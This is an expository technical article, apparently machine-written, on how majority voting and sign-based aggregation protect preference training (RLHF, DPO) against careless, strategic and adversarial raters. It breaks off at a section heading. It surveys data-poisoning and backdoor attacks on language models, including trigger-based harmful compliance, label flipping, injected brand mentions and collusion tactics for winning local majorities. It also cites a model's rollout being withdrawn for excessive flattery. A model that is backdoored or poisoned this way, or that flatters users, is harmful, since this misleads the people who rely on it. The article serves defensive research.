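# Majority-vote and sign-based aggregation for preference training with adversarial raters

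## Preference training, its raters and the places where a vote can be taken

In preference training, developers adjust an AI model towards answers that people, or other AI models, prefer. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. Developers find it hard to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Preference training uses many such judgments to adjust the model.

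Preference training depends on the raters who give the verdicts. Some may answer without reading, some may have unusual tastes, and some may want the model to turn out badly. Researchers have proposed several forms of voting to deal with unreliable raters. One takes the majority verdict. Others keep only the sign, plus or minus, of each participant's contribution, so that larger contributions don't get more weight. Whether these rules protect the trained model depends on how verdicts are used in training and on what the unreliable participants can do.

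### From a comparison to a trained model

A comparison consists of one prompt and two candidate answers, A and B. A rater, either a person or an AI model, says which answer is better. This verdict is the preference label, written as +1 for A and −1 for B.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual four steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters judge the language model's outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

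Labels contain no scores, so the third step needs an assumption that links the two. A popular choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the collected labels as probable as possible under this formula, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss. For a label s on one comparison, the loss is −log σ(s × d). It is close to zero when d has the same sign as the label and a large magnitude, and it grows steadily with the magnitude of d when the signs differ.

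Suppose the reward model puts A one unit above B, so d = 1, and suppose for simplicity that training adjusts d directly, with a step size of 1. A label of +1 raises d by 1 − σ(1) = 0.27, to 1.27. A label of −1 lowers it by σ(1) = 0.73, to 0.27. If the model's ranking is correct, the false label therefore moves d almost three times as far as the true one, because the logistic loss produces a larger update when a label contradicts the model's prediction. The two results differ by exactly 1, whatever the starting value of d.

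When many raters label the same comparison, their pushes balance where σ(d), the sigmoid of the reward difference d, equals the share of +1 labels. If nine raters in ten prefer A, d settles at about 2.20. If two of those nine reverse their labels, d settles at about 0.85, less than half its earlier value, even though the majority still prefers A.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning step, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before preference training. A number β sets the price of moving away from that reference. The best possible model for this goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability π₀(y) of each answer y by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.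 Turned round, the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is

d = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B))

and DPO puts this d into the same logistic loss. With β = 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B has an implied difference of 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers A. Each label now acts on the language model itself, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other. As with the reward model, the push is largest where the current ordering disagrees most with the label.

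DPO is in wide use. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models whose developers used it, and the Jais 2 team itself trained on more than 200,000 pairs, with a leading AI model as the judge. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), an AI judge scored several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers formed a comparison pair. For general helpfulness, the developers kept the pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers from data platforms still help through preference selection. A majority vote needs several raters, so it can't be taken when a single judge model labels every comparison.

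### Four kinds of problem rater

A careless rater makes mistakes through haste, fatigue or misunderstanding. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists mistakes from limited time, attention or care separately from deliberate poisoning of the data. If careless labels were coin flips, they would weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer A, and a quarter of all labels are coin flips. The share for A falls to 72.5% and the fitted difference falls from 1.39 to 0.97, but A keeps its majority.

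Real careless errors may lean in one direction, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared raters who judged harmfulness consistently with those who did not. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The study used harm ratings instead of comparisons and does not establish which group was right, but its results make it risky to assume that careless errors cancel out.

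An honestly dissenting rater reports a real preference that most others do not share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Such differences are called heterogeneity, as opposed to error. Whether a developer should treat a dissenting label as noise depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that when raters stand in for the designers, the target is the designers' own view and disagreement can count as noise. In Coyne's second case, raters provide evidence about a community's standards, so the developer should estimate the spread of opinion, and the percentage on each side is a better summary than the winner. In the third, raters hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public, and majority rule is the default way to settle a dispute, though it needs a moral argument behind it.

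A strategic rater has a real preference but misreports it to pull the result further in that direction. A rater who would honestly choose A over B six times in ten has a reward difference of about 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Choosing A every time instead implies an infinite difference. A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF is not strategyproof when raters choose with some randomness, because a rater can steer the trained model by shifting the odds of each choice.

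An adversarial rater labels comparisons to damage the model or steer it towards a chosen behaviour, possibly in collusion with others. The share of adversarial raters is α. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, contrast such attackers with random noise because an attacker picks which labels to corrupt. The attacker may reverse the labels on existing comparisons (a label flip) or add crafted comparisons to the data (an injection).

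All four kinds of rater can produce the same −1 on the same comparison, so they can't be distinguished by that label alone. *Open Problems* classes poisoning by individual raters as a tractable problem, which better selection and quality checks can address. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, are less hopeful about tasks that have no agreed right answer, such as content moderation. In these tasks, a strategic participant can always claim that their data are sincere, and a developer who discards outliers may be discarding a minority's views. Many comparisons have no known answer, which limits quality checks that rely on one.

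### What "Byzantine" means

Much of the theory of voting in machine learning grew out of work on computer failures in networks. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem through generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Lamport wanted a nationality that would offend nobody and first chose Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country. He changed it to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere. "Byzantine" now describes any participant who may behave arbitrarily.

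Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea to distributed training, in which many machines work on one model. Each machine uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, which is a list with one number for each adjustable parameter. Each number shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose. A central server averages the lists and uses the result to update the parameters. The Byzantine machines can send any list and work together, and they know the server's rule and what the honest machines have sent.

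One such machine can set an average to any value. Suppose nine honest machines send +1 for some parameter. The tenth can make the average −100 by sending −1009. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one machine can likewise control every rule that adds up the lists with fixed non-zero weights. But as long as more than half of the numbers come from honest machines, the median lies between two honest numbers, however extreme the rest are. In the example, the median stays at +1, and a vote on the signs comes out positive, nine to one.

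A Byzantine rater, by analogy, knows the other raters' labels and the rule for combining them, and can coordinate with accomplices. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds against such a rater also holds against weaker attackers and careless raters.

### Four places for a sign

Preference training offers four points at which a developer can reduce a contribution to plus or minus.

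The earliest place a vote can be taken is among the labels on one comparison. Several raters judge the same two answers, and the developer adds up their +1s and −1s and uses only the sign of the sum in training. This requires paying for several judgments of each comparison.

A developer can also take the vote on the signs of the raters' gradients. Training computes a separate gradient from each rater's comparisons and keeps only the sign of each entry. For each parameter, the majority sign determines the direction of the step. This algorithm, signSGD with majority vote, requires a record of which rater gave which label.

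Training can instead use the sign in the loss on the pooled data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with one that depends only on whether the sign of d agrees with the label. One randomly drawn rater per comparison is enough, and the developer does not need to know who the raters are.

Lastly, the developer can fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels. For any two answers A and B, the developer then counts how many of these functions favour A, or takes the median of the scores they give to each answer. The median is also a sign-based aggregate, since it is the value with as many scores above it as below.

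### What one bit rules out and what it leaves open

The attack on averaging worked because a machine could send −1009. A rater cannot send such an extreme value, because a preference label is one bit. With the logistic loss, a single label changes d by less than one step size, whatever the rater intends.

Yang and colleagues give an exact limit for log-linear models, in which each answer has a fixed feature vector and a weighted sum of those features determines the answer's probability. Reversing one label shifts that comparison's contribution to the DPO gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, regardless of the model's current weights. In their setup each feature vector has length at most 1, so the shift is never larger than 2β.

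Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, make the same distinction in distributed training. Their attackers hold data with false labels but otherwise follow the procedure. For softmax regression, which extends the logistic model to several classes, Peng and colleagues proved that the attackers' gradients stay within a fixed distance of the honest average. Byzantine machines have no such limit. The distance also stayed bounded in experiments with small neural networks on images, where one machine in ten had false labels. Preference data therefore already has part of the protection that medians and signs bring to ordinary distributed training, even without a vote.

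The rater still controls the direction of the label. A group that agrees on a target can push labels toward it on every relevant comparison, and a group that knows the other raters' labels can concentrate on comparisons where the honest vote is close.

The choice of comparisons matters as much. In the log-linear case, flipping a label changes almost nothing if the two answers are nearly identical, but can have the full effect if they are very different. An attacker who can write the prompts and answers also chooses the features, and may be able to add as many comparisons as needed. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied systems that learn a personal model for each user alongside a shared one. The attacker works out which personal model would move the shared model to the attacker's target, then supplies enough examples, labelled as that personal model would label them, for the system to learn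 it. They proved that, when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), such a dataset can do the same harm as a gradient attack that settles down over time. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced some to random-level performance in a worst-case setting by poisoning as little as 1% of the training points. In both studies the attackers crafted their own data points. A rater who only judges a limited number of comparisons chosen by the developer has much less scope to attack.

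## Attacks on preference data and what they achieved

Researchers have run many controlled attacks on preference training, mostly on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They had to corrupt between 0.3% and 50% of the data, depending on the goal, the training method and how freely the attacker could choose comparisons. Almost all of these experiments give each comparison a single label, so they measure what an attacker can do when raters don't vote on each comparison.

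### Ways into the data

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways an attacker can plant false labels. The attacker can sign up as a rater on a crowdwork platform, get hired through an outsourcing firm, bribe existing raters, open fake accounts, or infect users' devices with malware that submits labels for them. Each method has a limit, such as the number of accounts or the money for bribes, so most studies limit the attacker to a fixed number of labels.

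Millions of strangers can click the feedback buttons in a chat product. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) warn that preference data is already hard to check and would become harder if developers fed these clicks into training automatically. Many developers download public datasets because collecting comparisons is expensive. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who adds comparisons to such datasets. The service that runs the training could also be hostile. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that searches a customer's data for comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses only their labels.

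Spammers have attacked user feedback in a deployed system, although the target was a spam filter rather than a language model. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

Other well-known problems with feedback involved no hostile rater. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said in May 2025 that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users who sincerely like agreeable answers can produce this effect unintentionally, and a majority vote among them might not remove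 it.

Inc. magazine reported in June 2025 that spam from unqualified contributors had troubled the data contractor Scale AI in its work for Google. People who submit poor work to collect the pay are careless raters rather than adversarial ones. Rigging votes on a public leaderboard would be adversarial, but the best-known demonstration was a simulation. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

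### Backdoors

In many experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret cue called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the attack.

Rando and Tramèr wanted a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is a rater who writes harmful prompts containing the trigger and labels the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this rater on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which the person who wrote each prompt also judged the two answers. They tested the attack on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

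The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before the attack, the smaller reward model ranked the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 of them, reduced its accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have detected the attack.

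Corrupting the language model took much more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained the language model against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and doubted that a real attacker could control so much data. During PPO the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label anything. The researchers also suggested that RLHF tolerates false labels because it has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest raters.

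This robustness has limits, since poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough when the attacker targeted only one harmful topic, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. The same share was also enough when PPO went through the prompts twice, but the effect was weaker. Once the attack succeeded, PPO spread the behaviour to topics absent from the poisoned data, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not. The experiment also assumed that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the PPO stage and did not check for hostile labels.

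With DPO, false labels act on the language model directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested a similar backdoor on the same Anthropic data with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters each. When they poisoned comparisons chosen at random, they needed 4–5% of the data, about as much as Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. When they chose comparisons on which a cleanly trained copy of the model most strongly favoured the honest answer, poisoning 0.5% of the data had a similar effect.

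The paper presents this as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. Its random-selection results suggest that most of the difference comes from how the comparisons were selected. Selecting comparisons helped much less in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, where poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

The 0.5% figure also depends on long training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the model with 0.5% selected poison scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poison. After five passes, the scores were 3.42 and 2.26. The attacker also needs a good copy of the target model, because the most influential comparisons differ between models. Llama 2's list of these comparisons had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, and those two lists shared 22% of their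 top entries.

The effect of an attack varies even more between models than between training methods. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran the same attacks on 22 models, all trained with DPO. One attack changed 3% of the comparisons by adding a trigger to the prompt and inserting the name of a company or political subject into the preferred answer. The average increase in how often the trained model mentioned the name when it saw the trigger, taken over four names, ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b.

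Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant. The effect also depended on the name. For Llama-3.1-8b, one name gained 47 points and another gained less than 1. Fu and colleagues suggest that the differences between models come from pre-training data, architecture and training methods, but they did not isolate a cause.

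A second attack swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of a different dataset and added a trigger, so that the model would become worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Across the 22 models, helpfulness scores dropped by 21 to 58 points and honesty scores by at most 12. The study also compared training methods on one model, Llama-2-7b. A variant of DPO designed for randomly wrong labels reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, which limits overfitting, reduced it to 22.7.

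Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.01% and 5% and found that each additional percentage point multiplied the name's frequency by about the same factor.

A trigger can be broader than a fixed phrase. When Fu and colleagues poisoned comparisons that mentioned either of two years, the models also misbehaved for later years that did not appear in the training data. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO with a trigger that covers a whole kind of user, those who make violent requests in an angry tone. They built a set of more than 5,000 angry expressions, used a small representative selection in the poisoned data, and tested the model on expressions it had not seen. The attack carried over to new wording much better than attacks with fixed triggers did. A developer can't defend against such a backdoor by searching the data for one rare word.

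### Attacks without a trigger

Some attackers want to change what the model does for everyone. Wu and colleagues studied one such goal, making the reward model rank a chosen answer above or below the others. The attacker can only flip labels, and does so on comparisons involving answers similar to the target. On a LLaMA-7B reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons of harmfulness, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, was completely successful in both directions. In the test of raising an answer's rank, the target was the answer that a clean reward model had ranked lowest.

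Wu and colleagues then trained a language model against such reward models. It chose the target answer less than 1% of the time with no attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. They ran the language-model experiments only once because of the cost, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the results with and without an attack is very large.

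The same kind of attack was much weaker in two of three simulated robot tasks, where flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of just over 50%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the language data, which has a limited set of prompts and many nearly identical answers, so flipping a few labels on near-copies of the target is enough to change its score. They also tested four existing defences, including removing outliers and removing the comparisons that the model fits worst. None worked consistently, and the attack's success rate on the language data stayed close to 100%.

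*RLHFPoison* (2023) aims to make the model write longer answers. The attack flips existing comparisons so that the longer answer wins, using only pairs that a clean reward model scores similarly, to limit other damage. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues repeated this attack with DPO on three models and two large datasets. Flipping 5% of the labels made answers 25% to 163% longer on average, depending on the model and dataset.

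Baumgärtner and colleagues added new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. Their attacker wanted the model to mention a certain company or group favourably or unfavourably. Another language model rewrote good answers to include such a mention, and the attacker added pairs in which the rewritten answer was preferred to an answer the original raters had rejected. Other added pairs trained the reward model to prefer the wanted tone to the opposite one. The additions came to 1% of a dataset of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit and 4.6% of an Anthropic dataset of 44,000.

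The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model with best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and tone. Favourable mentions were easier to plant. For all six subjects on the Anthropic data and four of six on the Reddit data, at least 95% of answers contained a favourable mention, even when the prompt was unrelated to the subject.

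The attacker had also poisoned the examples on which the language model trained before the first round. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it selected few with the planted mentions until most of the answers contained them. They therefore recommend taking the data for the reward model and for fine-tuning from different sources.

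### Why the shares differ so much

The table shows how much the experiments differ in what the attacker could change and in what counted as success.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Training | Goal | Share and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Labels near the target | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | One chosen answer wins | 0.3% for the reward model; 93% success after reinforcement learning at 1% |
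| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Reward model, then PPO | Harmful answers on a trigger | 0.5% for the reward model; about 5% for the language model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels | DPO | Harmful answers on a trigger | 0.5% if selected; 4–5% if random |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds whole comparisons | Reward model, then best-of-N | Favourable or unfavourable mentions | 1–4.6%; 18 of 24 goals reached |
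| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and preferred answers | DPO | Mentions of a name on a trigger | 3%; increase of 1 to 82 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels only | DPO | Harmful answers in general | 25% if selected had the effect of 50% if random |

Attacks with a secret trigger differ from those without one mainly in how much honest data opposes them. Honest raters don't use the trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the attacker's comparisons, even if these are just 0.5% of the dataset. An attacker who wants harmful answers to ordinary prompts has to outweigh thousands of honest labels on similar prompts. This explains why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the data with a trigger and 25% without one.

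An attacker with a narrow goal has a similar advantage. Few honest comparisons bear on one particular answer, so there is little to counteract flipped labels on near-copies of it. An attacker who wants to make a model harmful in general has to contend with honest labels on many topics.

An attack's measured success also depends on the stage at which researchers measure it. A reward model can misrank pairs without the language model ever producing the bad answer, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the language model writes. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, the attack always succeeded if the language model mentioned the subject in the attacker's desired tone in more than 5.3% of its samples before best-of-N training began. An attacker who can poison only the reward model may therefore need to target a behaviour that the language model already shows occasionally.

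The remaining differences come from the number of training passes, the base model and the attacker's knowledge, so no single percentage can describe how much poisoning preference training withstands.

### How many flips a target needs

When a log-linear model is trained with DPO, reversing one preference label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this to derive a lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must flip.

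The shift is fixed because of the slope of the logistic loss with respect to d, which is −(1 − σ(d)) for a label of +1 and σ(d) for a label of −1. The second minus the first is exactly 1, whatever the value of d. In the log-linear case d changes with the model's weights at a constant rate, β times the difference Δψ between the two answers' feature vectors. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by

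Δg = s × β × Δψ

where s is the original label.

Training stops where the gradients of all comparisons, together with a small penalty on the weights, add up to zero. Suppose the attacker wants training to stop at certain target weights. At those weights the clean data has some gradient g†, which would pull the model away from the target. The flips have to cancel it exactly. Since each one contributes a vector of length at most 2β, the attacker needs

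number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length ε, the numerator becomes ‖g†‖ − ε.

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 comparisons between a polite answer and a blunt one, with 800 labels favouring the polite answer. Suppose also that the only feature is +1 for polite and −1 for blunt, β is 0.1, and there is no penalty on the weights. Training on the clean labels then converges to σ(d) = 0.8. The attacker wants the model to be indifferent, which means d = 0. At that point each label contributes a gradient of size 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The 800 labels for the polite answer and the 200 for the blunt one contribute in opposite directions, so the net gradient is 60. Flipping a label reverses its contribution and so changes the total by 0.2, which makes the bound 60 / 0.2 = 300 flips. Here 300 flips are also enough, because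 they leave 500 labels on each side.

A smaller β lets the attacker succeed with fewer flips. It reduces the effect of each flip in the formula, but it weakens the honest labels by the same factor, and it moves the model further for a given balance of labels. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the log-odds between the two answers by 5 towards bluntness, compared with the reference model. DPO multiplies this shift by β, so the target is d = −0.5 when β is 0.1 and d = −2.5 when β is 0.5. The attacker has to reduce the polite share of labels to 38% in the first case and to 8% in the second, which takes about 420 and 725 flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that models trained with a lower β were easier to poison.

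Meeting the bound is necessary for an attack to succeed but not sufficient, because an attacker who can only flip labels has to build the required vector from existing comparisons, and there may be no combination that works. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They also give two approximate search methods and conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. For neural networks in general, the shift caused by a flip depends on the model's current weights, so the number of flips needed no longer follows directly.

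Redundancy in large datasets can also help the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues studied reward models with fixed features and showed that different sets of flips can produce exactly the same reward model if their feature differences add up to the same total. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets meet this condition, and the attacker can choose the one with the fewest flips. If the attacker can falsify any fraction of the labels on each comparison, finding that set is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

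They applied this to the attack that makes answers longer. It needed 20–30% fewer flips on a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and 8–13% fewer on one of about 74,000. On the larger dataset, however, the attack also lengthened answers by less, and in one model the increase fell from 55% to 27%. On a dataset of under 4,000 comparisons, with more features than training examples, it didn't reduce the number of flips. Their theory also implies that reaching a target takes more flips when the features are richer, as long as training leaves the features fixed.

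An attacker who injects new comparisons instead of flipping labels would need 600 that favour bluntness to reach indifference in the example. This is twice the number of flips, because each flip also removes an honest label. With 10,000 honest comparisons in the same proportions, the attacker would have to inject 6,000.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker must inject against RLHF and DPO. It generously assumes that the attacker can create a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Even so, the number needed depends on the size of the existing dataset, and Yang and colleagues summarise it as growing in proportion to that size. Nika and colleagues also conclude that the further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the more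 DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF, so DPO's apparent weakness in the backdoor experiments is not a general rule.

More honest data about the same behaviour also raises the number of flips an attacker needs, because it adds to g†. Unrelated data doesn't change that number. If the 1,000 comparisons on politeness sit in a dataset of 100,000 whose other comparisons don't involve politeness, the attacker still needs only 300 flips, which is 30% of the relevant labels and 0.3% of the whole dataset.

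### Small shares and local majorities

A majority vote on labels is taken separately for each comparison, so its protection depends on the share of false labels on that comparison. Adversarial raters can hold a majority on the comparisons they care about even when the overall share α is tiny. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, measures overall and per-item corruption separately, in a setting where a learner requests and averages many verdicts on the same item. Its global cost counts all the verdicts the attacker changes during training, and its local cost counts those changed on one item.

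Adding raters can lower the share of labels that an attacker needs to falsify. Suppose a developer has 30,000 comparisons with one label each, and an attacker can succeed by flipping 90 of them, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The developer then collects three labels per comparison and trains on the majority. If the honest raters agree with each other, the attacker needs two false labels on each of the 90 comparisons, or 180 in total. The number of false labels doubles, but the total number of labels triples to 90,000, so the share falls from 0.3% to 0.2%.

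This calculation assumes that the attacker can choose which comparisons to mislabel. Someone who clicks feedback buttons or controls the platform may be able to, but a paid rater who receives comparisons at random can't. Random assignment also means that accomplices will rarely label the same comparison, so voting gives much more protection when the developer assigns comparisons this way.

Who writes the comparisons also matters. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the hostile rater wrote the prompt and judged the answers alone. They note that having a second person judge the answers could make training more robust. An honest second rater would reject most of the attacker's labels, because they mark the more harmful answer as the better one.

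Many of the comparisons that Baumgärtner and colleagues injected would probably pass such a check. The attacker paired a well-written answer containing the planted mention with an answer that the original raters had rejected. On the Reddit data, a reward model trained only on clean comparisons scored the planted answer higher in about 80% of these pairs. Honest raters would probably often prefer it too, and their votes would then confirm the attacker's label.

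## Majority vote on the label of a single comparison

The simplest way to use a vote is to collect several raters' labels on the same comparison and take the majority. Suppose that the comparison has a correct label and that each honest rater reports it with probability p, independently of the others. Both assumptions often fail, but they let us calculate how many adversarial raters the vote can tolerate.

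### How many adversaries a vote can absorb

The worst an adversarial rater can do to a single vote is to cast the wrong label every time. That takes knowledge of the correct label, so such adversaries are called informed here. If they make up a share α of a very large panel, the honest share is 1 − α, and a fraction p of the honest raters vote correctly. The share of correct votes is then (1 − α)p. The majority is right if

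(1 − α)p > 1/2, or equivalently α < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest raters never err, majority vote tolerates any adversarial fraction α below one half. The limit falls to 44% when honest raters are right with probability p = 0.9, to one third at p = 0.75, and to 17% at p = 0.6, because honest mistakes reduce the majority's margin. Convergence theorems for voting on gradients rely on the same condition.

Other adversaries don't know the correct label. They form a judgment as noisy as anyone else's and report the opposite, so they vote correctly with probability 1 − p. The share of correct votes becomes

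(1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2α)(p − 1/2)

If p is above one half, this exceeds one half for every α below one half. These adversaries do less harm because their mistakes turn into correct votes.

Small panels are less predictable. The table gives the chance that a vote among nine raters is right when p = 0.75.

| Adversaries among the nine | Informed | Inverting their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
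| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 53% | 73% |
| 4 | 24% | 58% |

With two informed adversaries, for example, at least five of the seven honest raters must be right for the majority label to be correct. With three, the six honest raters average 4.5 correct votes, half of the nine, and the majority label is correct only slightly more than half the time.

Collusion helps adversaries who are unsure of the answer. Suppose three of them share their judgments and all vote against the answer most of them believe is correct. Their majority judgment is right 84% of the time, which reduces the accuracy of the nine-rater vote from 73% to 61%. A large group of colluders could identify the correct label almost every time, which would lower the tolerable share of adversaries from one half to 1 − 1/(2p). Many attackers can identify the correct label without colluding. For example,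 someone who wants a model to give harmful answers can usually see which of two answers is more harmful, so a cautious developer should plan for informed adversaries.

Knowing how the others voted doesn't let an adversary do more damage on that comparison, since a wrong vote is already the worst option. But it lets adversaries vote honestly whenever their votes wouldn't change the outcome. They then cast fewer wrong votes overall, which makes them harder to catch by weighting raters by reliability.

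### From a pool of raters to a panel

Developers draw each panel from a larger pool of raters, so the number of adversaries varies from one comparison to the next. If 20% of a large pool is adversarial, a random panel of nine has 1.8 adversaries on average, but about 26% of panels have three or more.

If 20% of the pool are informed adversaries and p = 0.75, each vote is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and a nine-rater vote is right about 73% of the time. The developer therefore pays for nine labels and gets slightly less accuracy than the 75% a single honest rater would provide. Larger panels help because 20% is below the one-third limit. The vote is right 85% of the time with 25 raters and 98% with 101. Above the limit, larger panels lower accuracy. If 40% of the pool is adversarial, accuracy falls from 38% with nine raters to 16% with 101.

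These figures assume that the developer assigns raters at random. Adversaries can do more damage if raters choose their own tasks. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters, 20 of them adversarial, labels 10,000 comparisons with nine raters each, so everyone labels 90. Under random assignment, the chance that adversaries form a majority on a given comparison is less than one in a million, and overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 94%. If the adversaries can pick their tasks, they can split into four groups of five, and each group can guarantee itself a majority on 90 comparisons. Together, 2% of the raters would then control the labels on 360 comparisons, or 3.6% of the data, which is twelve times the share of labels that Wu and colleagues had to flip.

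Fake accounts raise α because it is the adversarial share of accounts, not of people. If one person adds 500 accounts to a pool of 1,000 honest raters with p = 0.75, that person holds a third of the votes, and α reaches the limit.

### What agreement rates imply

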